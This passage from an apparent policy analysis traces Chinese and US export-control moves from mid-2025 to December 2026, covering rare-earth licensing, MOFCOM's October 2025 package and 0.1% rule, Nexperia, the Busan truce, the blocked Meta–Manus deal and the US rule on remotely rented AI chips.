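One day after the Geneva deal, the US Commerce Department warned that using Huawei's Ascend AI chips anywhere in the world risked breaking American export controls. MOFCOM said the warning undermined the agreement and that anyone who helped carry out the US measures might be breaking Chinese law. Washington accused Beijing of holding back rare earths. It then restricted sales to China of aircraft parts and chip design software, and could offer to lift these restrictions at the next meeting.

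That meeting took place in London on 9 and 10 June. China agreed to approve more licences, and the United States lifted the new restrictions. JL Mag, a Chinese company that supplies magnets to Tesla and Bosch, said around then that it had begun receiving licences for the US, Europe and Southeast Asia. CLEPA later reported in *Progress in export license processing* that exporters had received 50–60% of the licences they had requested.

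The European Union had less success. At a summit in July it asked China for longer licences or an end to licensing for exports to Europe, and Arise News reports that it got neither. China agreed to a channel for urgent cases. Two months later Jens Eskelund, president of the EU Chamber of Commerce in China, said there had been no "material shift since the summit", according to StratNews Global. Companies surveyed by the chamber had received only 19 of the 141 licences they had applied for, according to Table.Media's *Survey* (2025).

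These figures probably make the licensing look stricter than it was. Companies with problems are the most likely to turn to the chamber, and an application without a licence may be pending rather than refused. Chinese customs data show that magnet exports, including those to Europe, rose sharply after June, but S&P Global wrote in July 2026 that exports of rare earths and magnets had yet to recover. The two accounts may differ because total magnet exports include a lot of ordinary neodymium magnets, which never needed a licence.

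In July, MOFCOM and the science ministry added technology for making battery cathodes to the technology catalogue and tightened limits on lithium processing technology. The campaign against mineral smuggling continued over the summer, focusing on false declarations, hidden cargo and shipments through third countries. On 13 September, the day before trade talks in Madrid, MOFCOM opened an anti-dumping investigation into American analog chips, which handle signals such as sound and voltage, and a second investigation into whether US chip policy discriminated against China.

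### The Affiliates Rule and the October package

On 29 September the US Commerce Department issued the Affiliates Rule, which extended Entity List restrictions to any company at least 50% owned by listed ones. Chinese groups on the list could no longer buy controlled American goods through an unlisted subsidiary. The rule covered about 20,000 Chinese companies, according to Caixin (2025). MOFCOM condemned it about an hour after its release, according to Geopolitechs.

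MOFCOM responded on 9 October with six export control announcements and added 14 names to the Unreliable Entity List. It had probably prepared much of the package before the Affiliates Rule came out, because the ten days in between, most of them a national holiday, were a short time to write and approve detailed technical lists for batteries, furnaces and diamond powder. The one part that looks newly written is China's own 50% ownership rule. *China Imposes Extraterritorial Export Control Measures Over Rare Earth Items* (2025), by the law firm Jones Day, also treats that rule as a direct response.

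The most important of the six is Announcement No. 61, the first detailed use of MOFCOM's power over trade between foreign countries. CSET translated it as *Ministry of Commerce Notice 2025 No. 61* (2025). Companies outside mainland China would need a MOFCOM licence to export any of these to a third country:

- listed foreign-made items in which certain Chinese rare earths make up 0.1% or more of the value
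- listed items made abroad with Chinese technology for mining, refining or recycling rare earths or making magnets
- listed items that come from China

Under the Chinese text, the technology rule applies if the technology comes from China, even if the rare earths do not, and the law firms read it that way too. An Australian refinery that used a Chinese separation process on Australian ore could therefore need a Chinese licence to sell dysprosium to Japan. CSET's English wording suggests instead that the rule applies only if the rare earths are also Chinese.

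### What the 0.1% rule covers

Many accounts described Announcement No. 61 as a rule about any product with a trace of Chinese rare earths. The law firm Crowell & Moring wrote that the October announcements together regulate "any products that directly or indirectly contain" such materials. The annex to No. 61 is a good deal narrower. For the 0.1% rule, the foreign-made item has to be one of these:

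- a samarium-cobalt magnet, or a neodymium magnet containing terbium or dysprosium
- a part, component or module that contains such a magnet
- a sputtering target made from one of the seven April elements or certain of their alloys

This list does not include laptops, cars or finished chips, even chips made using a controlled target. But the phrase "parts, components, and modules" could cover almost anything with a motor inside. CISTEC points out that nobody knew whether the April exemption for motors and speakers would still apply. MOFCOM's model notice for customers is also confusing, because it applies the threshold to any item "that can be used independently", which sounds like a finished product.

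If a Japanese company builds a $500 electric motor whose magnets contain $2 worth of Chinese dysprosium, the dysprosium makes up 0.4% of the motor's value, four times the 0.1% threshold. If the motor counts as a component, the company needs a licence from Beijing to sell it to a customer in Germany. If the same motor goes into a $3,000 machine, the share falls to 0.07%, and the machine would be outside the rule even if MOFCOM treated it as a listed item. In a February 2026 guide, *中国におけるレアアース輸出管理の新たな動向*, the Japan External Trade Organization (JETRO) says it is still unclear how companies should calculate the share.

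The 0.1% threshold is much stricter than the usual American de minimis threshold of 25%, at which the motor would need $125 of controlled content to be covered. But MOFCOM's spokesperson fairly pointed out that the United States applies a 0% threshold to some goods, which include some of the chip-making machines in the December 2024 round. The American rules also cover a far wider range of products than magnets and targets.

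The rules would have required heavy paperwork. Each seller in the supply chain would have had to give the next buyer a notice stating the percentage of Chinese rare earths in the product, and MOFCOM would have treated only the Chinese version of a foreign company's application as definitive. Exporters of goods for medical emergencies and disaster relief needed no licence but had to email the ministry within ten working days.

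### Who could get a licence

MOFCOM would refuse licences "in principle" for foreign military users, for military purposes, and for companies on its export control list or watch list. The same would apply to subsidiaries in which a listed company held 50% or more. Companies on the watch list usually face closer scrutiny rather than refusal, so refusing them licences would have been a large change. The ownership test is slightly looser than the American one, which adds together the stakes of several listed owners. MOFCOM's text mentions only the share held by a single parent.

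Applications connected with advanced chips and AI would go through case-by-case review. This applied to:

- research on or production of logic chips at 14 nanometres or below, or memory chips with 256 or more layers
- equipment and materials for making those chips
- research on AI with potential military uses

Logic chips are processors, including the ones that train AI models, and 14 nanometres is close to the threshold that the United States set in its 2022 controls on China. Every leading AI chip falls well below it. MOFCOM could therefore delay shipments of magnets or sputtering targets to the factories that make Nvidia's processors, although the processors themselves would not need a Chinese licence. The Dutch company ASML, which makes the lithography machines that those factories depend on, was preparing for disruption, according to a source cited by Geopolitechs.

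Applications reviewed case by case can still be approved, and JETRO could not say how this review would differ from an ordinary licence review. The AI clause is even vaguer, because the announcement does not define "potential military uses", which nearly any capable model has.

South Korean media reported that, after the April controls, China wrote to Korean makers of batteries, displays and other equipment, telling them not to sell products containing Chinese heavy rare earths to American military contractors. In October, Announcement No. 61 turned this kind of private warning about sales between foreign companies into a published rule with a threshold.

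### The other October measures

Announcement No. 62 controlled the technology for mining, refining and recycling rare earths and for making magnets, along with the skills to assemble and repair the production lines. It also barred Chinese citizens from giving substantial help to such foreign projects without permission. Since 2022, US rules have similarly limited what US citizens may do for advanced chip factories in China.

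The remaining four announcements covered goods. The law firm Han Kun lists them in *中国出口管制新规要点解析* (2025):

- lithium-ion batteries that store at least 300 watt-hours per kilogram, more than most electric car batteries, along with cathode materials and artificial graphite for anodes
- fine synthetic diamond powder and diamond saws and wheels, which manufacturers use to cut and polish chip wafers, among other things
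- equipment and chemicals for processing rare earths
- five more rare earths: holmium, erbium, thulium, europium and ytterbium

Most of the 14 companies added to the Unreliable Entity List were in defence, but the one that mattered to the chip industry was TechInsights, a Canadian firm that takes chips apart to find out who made them and how. In 2023 it had shown that Huawei's new phone contained an advanced Chinese-made processor, which caused some embarrassment in Washington. The listing barred Chinese organisations from passing it information. Earlier in the year MOFCOM had listed Illumina, an American maker of gene-sequencing machines, and the drone maker Skydio.

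MOFCOM said on 9 October that foreign organisations had been passing Chinese rare earths on to military users, and called the scope of the controls "limited", according to SMM's *The Scope of Rare Earth Items Subject to This Round of Controls* (2025). A few days later it said that its controls were not bans and that all compliant civilian applications could get approval, though companies that had waited since April for a magnet licence had reason to doubt this. The ministry also compared its control list of about 900 items with the US list of more than 3,000, but its own list had held only about 700 in late 2024.

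Trump threatened an extra 100% tariff on Chinese goods from 1 November and controls on "critical software", and suggested he might cancel his meeting with Xi Jinping. Mayer Brown's *PRC Announces New Export Controls on Rare Earth and Battery Materials* (2025) noted that this left room for a negotiated resolution.

### Nexperia

A separate dispute was already stopping the supply of much simpler chips. Nexperia, based in the Dutch city of Nijmegen, makes cheap diodes and transistors by the billion, and a single car can contain hundreds of them. The United States put Nexperia's Chinese owner, Wingtech, on its Entity List in December 2024.

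On 30 September 2025 the Dutch government used a Cold War law on the supply of essential goods to gain the power to block or reverse decisions at Nexperia. It said it feared that the company's technology and production would leave Europe. An Amsterdam court then suspended the chief executive, Zhang Xuezheng, who founded Nexperia's owner, Wingtech. The Dutch order came one day after the Affiliates Rule, which would have extended American restrictions on Wingtech to Nexperia. The Dutch government denied acting at Washington's request, but court papers showed that US officials had told it in June that Zhang would probably have to go for Nexperia to be exempt.

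MOFCOM answered on 4 October by prohibiting Nexperia's Chinese unit and its subcontractors from exporting certain finished products. Nexperia made most of its wafers in Europe but sent about 70% of its output to China for cutting and packaging, so the ban cut customers off from chips whose wafers were made in Hamburg. Honda stopped a plant in Mexico and reduced production in the United States and Canada. Other carmakers warned that they had only weeks of stock left. The parts cost a few cents each, but a carmaker has to test and approve a replacement before using it.

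The ban became part of the wider bargaining between China and the United States. On 1 November MOFCOM said it would exempt eligible exports, and shipments for civilian use soon resumed. The Dutch government suspended its order on 19 November. By then the company had split in practice. The Dutch headquarters had stopped sending wafers to the Chinese factory, saying the factory had not paid for them, and the Chinese unit was looking for local suppliers. In February 2026 the Amsterdam court ordered an investigation into how the company had been run and kept Zhang suspended.

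### The truce

Negotiators settled the main terms in Kuala Lumpur in late October, and Trump and Xi endorsed them in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October. MOFCOM presented the deal as matching suspensions, in which the United States would suspend the Affiliates Rule, China would suspend its October export controls, and both would suspend their port fees. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) also lists several Chinese commitments that are not in MOFCOM's statement.

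| Side | Measure | Original terms |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Affiliates Rule | Suspended for one year from 10 November 2025 |
| United States | "Reciprocal" tariff | 24 points suspended until 10 November 2026; 10% stayed |
| United States | Tariff over fentanyl | Cut by 10 percentage points |
| United States | Port fees on Chinese ships | Suspended for one year from 10 November 2025 |
| China | The six October export control announcements | Suspended from 7 November 2025 to 10 November 2026 |
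| China | Ban on gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials for the US | Suspended from 9 November 2025 to 27 November 2026 |
| China | Retaliatory tariffs since 4 March 2025 | Suspended |
| China | Investigations into US chip companies | To be ended |

TVB News reported in *White House releases fact sheet with new details on U.S.-China trade deal* (2025) that the United States also dropped its threat of a 100% tariff. China agreed to buy 12 million tonnes of American soybeans by the end of 2025 and at least 25 million tonnes a year for the next three years.

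China's concessions were smaller in practice than they appear in the list, because several of the controls it suspended never took effect. The 0.1% rule and the rule on Chinese technology were due to start on 1 December, and the controls on batteries, diamond products and the five extra rare earths on 8 November. The US Affiliates Rule had been in force for six weeks. But companies had already begun to trace the rare earths in their products, and suspended rules can be reinstated. The two governments have since extended the main suspensions.

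The White House also said China would issue general licences for rare earths, gallium, germanium, antimony and graphite to American users and their suppliers. It called this "the de facto removal of controls China imposed since 2023". This overstates the change, because general licences expire and exporters must keep reporting where the goods go.

A table by the law firm Pillsbury shows that several Chinese controls stayed in force throughout the truce. Exporters still needed licences for the five metals controlled in February and the seven rare earths controlled in April, which had caused the factory stoppages. China also kept its ban on selling any Chinese dual-use item to the American military. The truce did not relax the American chip controls of 2022 to 2024.

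## 2026: the Manus review, new chip rules and the debate over China's leverage

The truce covered tariffs, port fees and export controls, but not American purchases of Chinese AI companies. In December 2025, two months after the Busan meeting, Meta announced that it was buying the start-up Manus for more than $2 billion. Manus makes an AI agent, a program that carries out multi-step tasks on its own.

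### The Manus case

Manus's founders started with companies registered in Beijing, then later moved the headquarters to Singapore, cut the workforce in China and looked for customers abroad. Zhou (2026), in *The Meta-Manus deal*, calls this a common pattern among Chinese start-ups seeking foreign capital and looser rules on exports, data and investment. Meta said Manus would have no Chinese owners after the sale and would stop operating in China.

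In early January the Financial Times reported that MOFCOM was looking into whether Manus had needed an export licence to move its staff and technology to Singapore. Cui Fan, the trade professor who had commented on the TikTok sale in 2020, had already called on his blog for an investigation. On 8 January MOFCOM spokesman He Yadong confirmed that the ministry and other departments would check Meta's purchase of Manus against the rules on export control, technology trade and overseas investment. Geopolitechs' *MOFCOM responds to Meta-Manus deal* suggested that China might not punish Manus, since the company seemed to have left the country completely.

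On 27 April the National Development and Reform Commission prohibited the purchase and told everyone involved to withdraw. Its one-line statement gave no reasons and did not name Meta, according to Associated Press' *China blocks Meta from acquiring AI startup Manus* (2026). Manus's website already described the company as part of Meta, so the two sides had to undo a deal they had apparently completed. Meta said it had complied fully with the law.

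By June Meta had cut Manus off from its data systems, and the founders were trying to raise $1 billion to buy the company back, as Stan (2026) reported in *Meta cuts Manus off from data systems, begins unwinding deal*. On 11 August Manus announced it would become independent again. It also said it would delete data some users had generated since 29 December, partly to satisfy regulators. The original founders were back in charge by early September, according to TechNode's *Manus resumes independent operations after Meta deal collapses* (2026).

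The prohibition came from the commission's office for foreign investment security review, not from MOFCOM. The ministry leads the review system with the commission, so it probably had a say. But the government used its investment powers to stop the deal, rather than the technology licensing that MOFCOM had raised in January.

Licensing was probably a weaker tool than investment review in the Manus case. MOFCOM would have had to show that a technology in its catalogue had left China without permission, which is difficult when much of the technology consists of what engineers know. The usual penalty is a fine. In an investment review, regulators can order the parties to sell shares or assets and restore the situation before the deal. According to Zhou, they also look at where a company's technology, staff and data come from, so moving the headquarters to Singapore did not help Manus. Licensing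 suited the TikTok case better because ByteDance was still a Chinese company with its algorithm in China when the ministries revised the catalogue.

### What the ministry did during the truce

In February 2026, during the truce with the United States, MOFCOM began adding Japanese companies and institutions to its export control list and watch list.

On 5 August it turned to the United States. MOFCOM complained that since Busan the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the American telecoms regulator, had kept adding restrictions on Chinese companies. The ministry's list of US measures covered telecoms operators, testing laboratories, drones, home routers and undersea cables, and more recently advanced robots and power inverters. China Daily's *Measures unveiled to counter US curbs* (2026) describes the main Chinese measures:

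- MOFCOM would review every export of drones, key drone parts and related technology to the United States case by case, with no simplified licensing.
- Six US entities could no longer deal with anyone in China, because MOFCOM said they had supported American sanctions over Xinjiang.
- China opened a national security review of imported printers and copiers.
- American certification agencies could no longer carry out follow-up factory inspections for China's compulsory product certificates.

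MOFCOM called this package "overall restrained", which seems fair. The drone and certification measures roughly matched what the FCC had done to Chinese companies, and the package did not cover rare earths or other minerals. The ministry threatened further countermeasures if Washington added new restrictions.

On AI, MOFCOM mostly issued statements. In July US officials said they would investigate, and might sanction, Chinese companies for "distilling" American models, which means training a model on the output of a stronger one. The ministry called the plan "AI hegemony" on 27 July, according to Global Times' *China slams US' planned probe, sanctions against Chinese AI firms* (2026). It argued that Chinese and American models are released at about the same time, and that many American companies distil Chinese models too. The first argument is weak, because a developer can start copying from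 a rival model as soon as it goes on sale. The second doesn't deny distillation, but it raises the question of why Washington would punish only one side for a common practice.

In October the US government ordered its civilian agencies to stop using AI products from Chinese companies and imposed sanctions on some Chinese companies over the theft of trade secrets. According to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026), MOFCOM objected to both on 20 October and promised "all necessary measures", but announced none. MOFCOM can do little about which products American agencies use, and China could hardly object on principle to a government choosing its own software.

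### The November rule on rented chips

American export controls restricted shipments of advanced chips to China but left a large gap, because a Chinese company could legally rent the same chips by the hour in a data centre in Malaysia or Thailand. On 16 November 2026 BIS, the US export control agency, issued a rule that it said was meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get round existing restrictions (BIS, 2026). Unusually, it added that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule.

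Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that a seller now needs a US licence to ship advanced chips anywhere in the world if it knows they will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", BIS's measure of a chip's computing power. Nvidia's H100, the leading AI chip of 2023, scores about 15,800, so roughly 760 of them would reach the threshold, while developers train the largest models on tens of thousands of chips. An operator can't avoid the threshold by spreading customers over several sites if it links those sites and runs them as one.

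The rule also requires licences for advanced chips sent to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk that buyers will pass them on to China. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt, but the exporter must still report the shipments. Data centres that already serve Chinese customers above the threshold have until 17 February 2027, 90 days after 19 November, to obtain a licence. Those that continue without one may face export restrictions themselves.

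Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has been the industry's best-known critic of chip controls. *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) covers the department's effort to close a gap in those controls.

MOFCOM replied on 17 November. Most of the statement repeated its standard argument about national security and supply chains, but the ending was stronger than usual. The ministry said China "will take countermeasures" if the United States insisted "on going its own way" (Global Times, *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors*, 2026). The foreign ministry used the milder phrase "necessary measures" on the same day. MOFCOM also asked for talks, which *China warns US of countermeasures over new AI chip remote access curbs* (Stanciuc, 2026) connects to the coming summit.

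The rule took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. They talked for about an hour in their third meeting of the year, after Beijing in May and Washington in September. Both spoke warmly about the relationship, and Trump asked China to buy more from American farmers. Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, quotes the consultant George Chen as saying that farm trade was easier to make progress on than AI or chip controls. Trump and Xi expected to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami.

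MOFCOM appears to have taken no countermeasure against the rule by early December. On 3 December a reporter asked the foreign ministry about Nvidia chips reportedly diverted to China, and its spokeswoman said only that China's position on the US controls was "consistent".

### Two more months

China extended its two main suspensions by two months each in November. On 9 November, a day before the first was due to expire, MOFCOM announced that the October 2025 controls would stay suspended until 10 January 2027, the new end date of the truce between the two governments. According to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026), this was part of a broader extension covering tariffs and other countermeasures. On 24 November, a week after threatening countermeasures over the chip rule, MOFCOM extended the suspension of its ban on selling gallium and certain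 other materials to the United States.

| Chinese control | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| October 2025 announcements, including the 0.1% rule | Suspended until 10 January 2027 |
| Ban on gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials for the US | Suspended until 27 January 2027 |
| Ban on dual-use exports to the US military | In force |
| April 2025 licences for seven rare earths | In force |
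| August 2026 reviews of drone exports to the US | In force |

Zhou Mi, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of International Trade and Economic Cooperation, told Global Times that the second extension showed "continued goodwill and flexibility". Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026) offers a less generous reading, that such a short extension reminds buyers that China can bring the controls back. The two readings are compatible, but the short period also suggests that China was keeping its options open until the two sides agreed on something more lasting.

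### What the controls have won

People who think the controls have given China real bargaining power mostly point to 2025. *From Industrial Policy to Coercion*, a briefing on American dependence on Chinese rare earths, argues that Beijing used its licences to extract concessions and that the result was "arguably" a détente in trade and technology. Its best evidence is a White House fact sheet on Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, which lists China's promise to address shortages of yttrium, scandium, neodymium and indium as an American achievement. In the case of yttrium, Washington was trying to regain access that American companies had without a Chinese licence until April 2025.

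The timing of the October 2025 package also supports this view. On the day China announced it, Baskaran wrote in *China's New Rare Earth and Magnet Restrictions Threaten U.S. Defense Supply Chains* (2025) that the controls strengthened Beijing's negotiating position before the Trump–Xi meeting. Three weeks later, the United States agreed to suspend the Affiliates Rule.

However, most of what Washington gave up was very new. The restrictions it lifted after the London talks were only weeks old, as was the Affiliates Rule, and the 100% tariff never took effect. The 10-point cut in the fentanyl tariff was a more substantial concession, but it was modest next to the tariffs that remained. The controls seem to have been much more effective at reversing recent American measures than at removing older ones.

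AI chips are a partial exception. In July 2025 Washington let Nvidia resume selling China the H20, a weakened AI chip whose sale there it had blocked in April, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick linked this to the deal over magnets. In December 2025 Trump said that Nvidia could also sell the stronger H200 to approved Chinese customers. Nvidia had lobbied hard for these sales, so it is hard to tell how much Chinese pressure contributed.

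### Whether they deter new chip rules

China has tried to use the metals as a deterrent. *Elemental Leverage*, by Richards and Hanacek, reports that China's chief trade negotiator, Li Chenggang, warned in August 2025 that China would restrict exports of the metals used in advanced technology if the United States kept tightening its technology controls. The United States issued the Affiliates Rule the following month.

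The truce did not stop new restrictions either. In May 2026 Washington moved to close a loophole that let the foreign units of Chinese companies obtain advanced chips. The November rule is stronger evidence, because the US issued it three days before a summit and less than two months before China's October 2025 controls were due to return. American officials either did not expect China to retaliate with rare earths or thought the rule was worth the risk. So far China has not retaliated that way.

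This doesn't prove there is no deterrence. Nobody outside the government can count the rules that Washington drafted and then dropped, and the Huang scandal made it politically damaging to do nothing about chips. But I am wary of a theory of deterrence that rests mainly on these unseen rules.

 

China's strongest measures may also be too severe to use against narrower US restrictions. If MOFCOM reinstated the 0.1% rule in a dispute over rented chips, it would hit manufacturers in Europe, Japan and South Korea as well as American ones, and would probably end the truce and bring back American tariffs. The threat is more believable as a response to a US measure as broad as the Affiliates Rule. As the FCC added restrictions in 2026, MOFCOM responded with narrower measures involving drones and printers.

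David Kemp makes a related argument in *Assessing the Real China Critical-Minerals Threat*, published in October 2026 by C3 Solutions, an American energy think tank. In Kemp's view, China dominates minerals mainly because of comparative advantage, domestic industrial policy and the West's retreat from a polluting business, not because of a plan to coerce other countries. Cutting off exports therefore deprives China of the benefits it built the industry to get, which probably limits how far it will go. April 2025 is a problem for this argument, because China cut supplies to almost every country, including many that had not provoked it, though it began to approve more licences within about two months.

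### The ministry's own account

MOFCOM describes its controls as lawful security measures that do not discriminate between countries, and rejects the idea that they are bargaining tools. On 1 December 2026, after the US government warned businesses about China's newer laws, the ministry defended those laws in similar terms. It said they were defensive and aimed at no particular country, and that companies that obeyed them had "nothing to worry about", according to Xinhua's *Chinese commerce ministry firmly opposes U.S. business advisory on China* (2026).

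The April 2025 licences, as written, fit this description reasonably well because they apply to exports to every country. The ban on gallium and the new drone reviews do not, because both name the United States. The word "defensive" is easier to accept, since Kemp, who does not support the Chinese government, also finds that China's controls have overwhelmingly been responses to restrictions by the United States and its allies.

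The suspensions are harder to reconcile with a security purpose. If selling gallium to American companies endangers China, it is unclear why the danger would stop for two months at a time while trade talks continue. The same objection applies to the United States, which called the Affiliates Rule a national security measure and then suspended it in a trade deal.

### Exports since the truce

China has maintained some pressure without using the suspended rules. In *Dismantling China's Supply-Chain Weapon*, a report for the Council on Foreign Relations, Teer (2026) finds that exports of most controlled materials rose again in late 2025 and the first half of 2026 but stayed well below normal. Teer cites a Bloomberg report from July 2026 that China was exporting 20% fewer magnets to the United States despite the truce. China has also approved far fewer general licences than the White House's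 account of the Busan deal implied.

Some of the shortfall could be due to weaker demand or to buyers having found other suppliers. But the April licensing requirements are still in force, and MOFCOM can use them to slow deliveries without announcing anything. This makes them more useful to China than the October rules, which look more impressive but would do China much more harm if it brought them back.

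### Alternative supply

Every shortage also gives customers a reason to buy elsewhere, so the controls could become less effective the more China uses them. Western governments have committed billions of dollars to mines, refineries and magnet factories since April 2025. In May 2025 the Australian company Lynas became the first to produce separated dysprosium commercially outside China, at its plant in Malaysia. In July 2025 the Pentagon agreed to invest in the American producer MP Materials, which planned to open a large new magnet factory in 2028.

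These projects are small next to Chinese production. Global Rift's *Why the West Can't Quit China's Rare Earths* (2026) cites International Energy Agency figures showing that China mines about 60% of the world's magnet rare earths, refines about 91% and makes about 94% of the strongest type of permanent magnet. All the production planned outside China would meet well under a fifth of world demand for rare earth magnets in 2035. *From Industrial Policy to Coercion* forecasts that most alternative projects will take until about 2035 to reach scale.

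Money for new plants may not be enough, because Chinese producers can usually sell more cheaply once the plants open. Teer therefore wants the United States and its allies to align their tariffs and government purchasing rules so that non-Chinese producers have reliable customers. He also wants them to threaten tighter limits on China's access to their markets and chip technology. Kemp is more sceptical of expensive intervention, since cheap Chinese minerals benefit American manufacturers as long as they can get them. The disagreement is largely over how likely China is to cut supplies again, and for how long.

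Alternative suppliers can weaken China's position without replacing it. Weapons makers need far fewer magnets than carmakers, so a few new plants could cover much of the military demand within several years. Car factories, the ones that had to stop in 2025, will probably depend on Chinese magnets for much longer.
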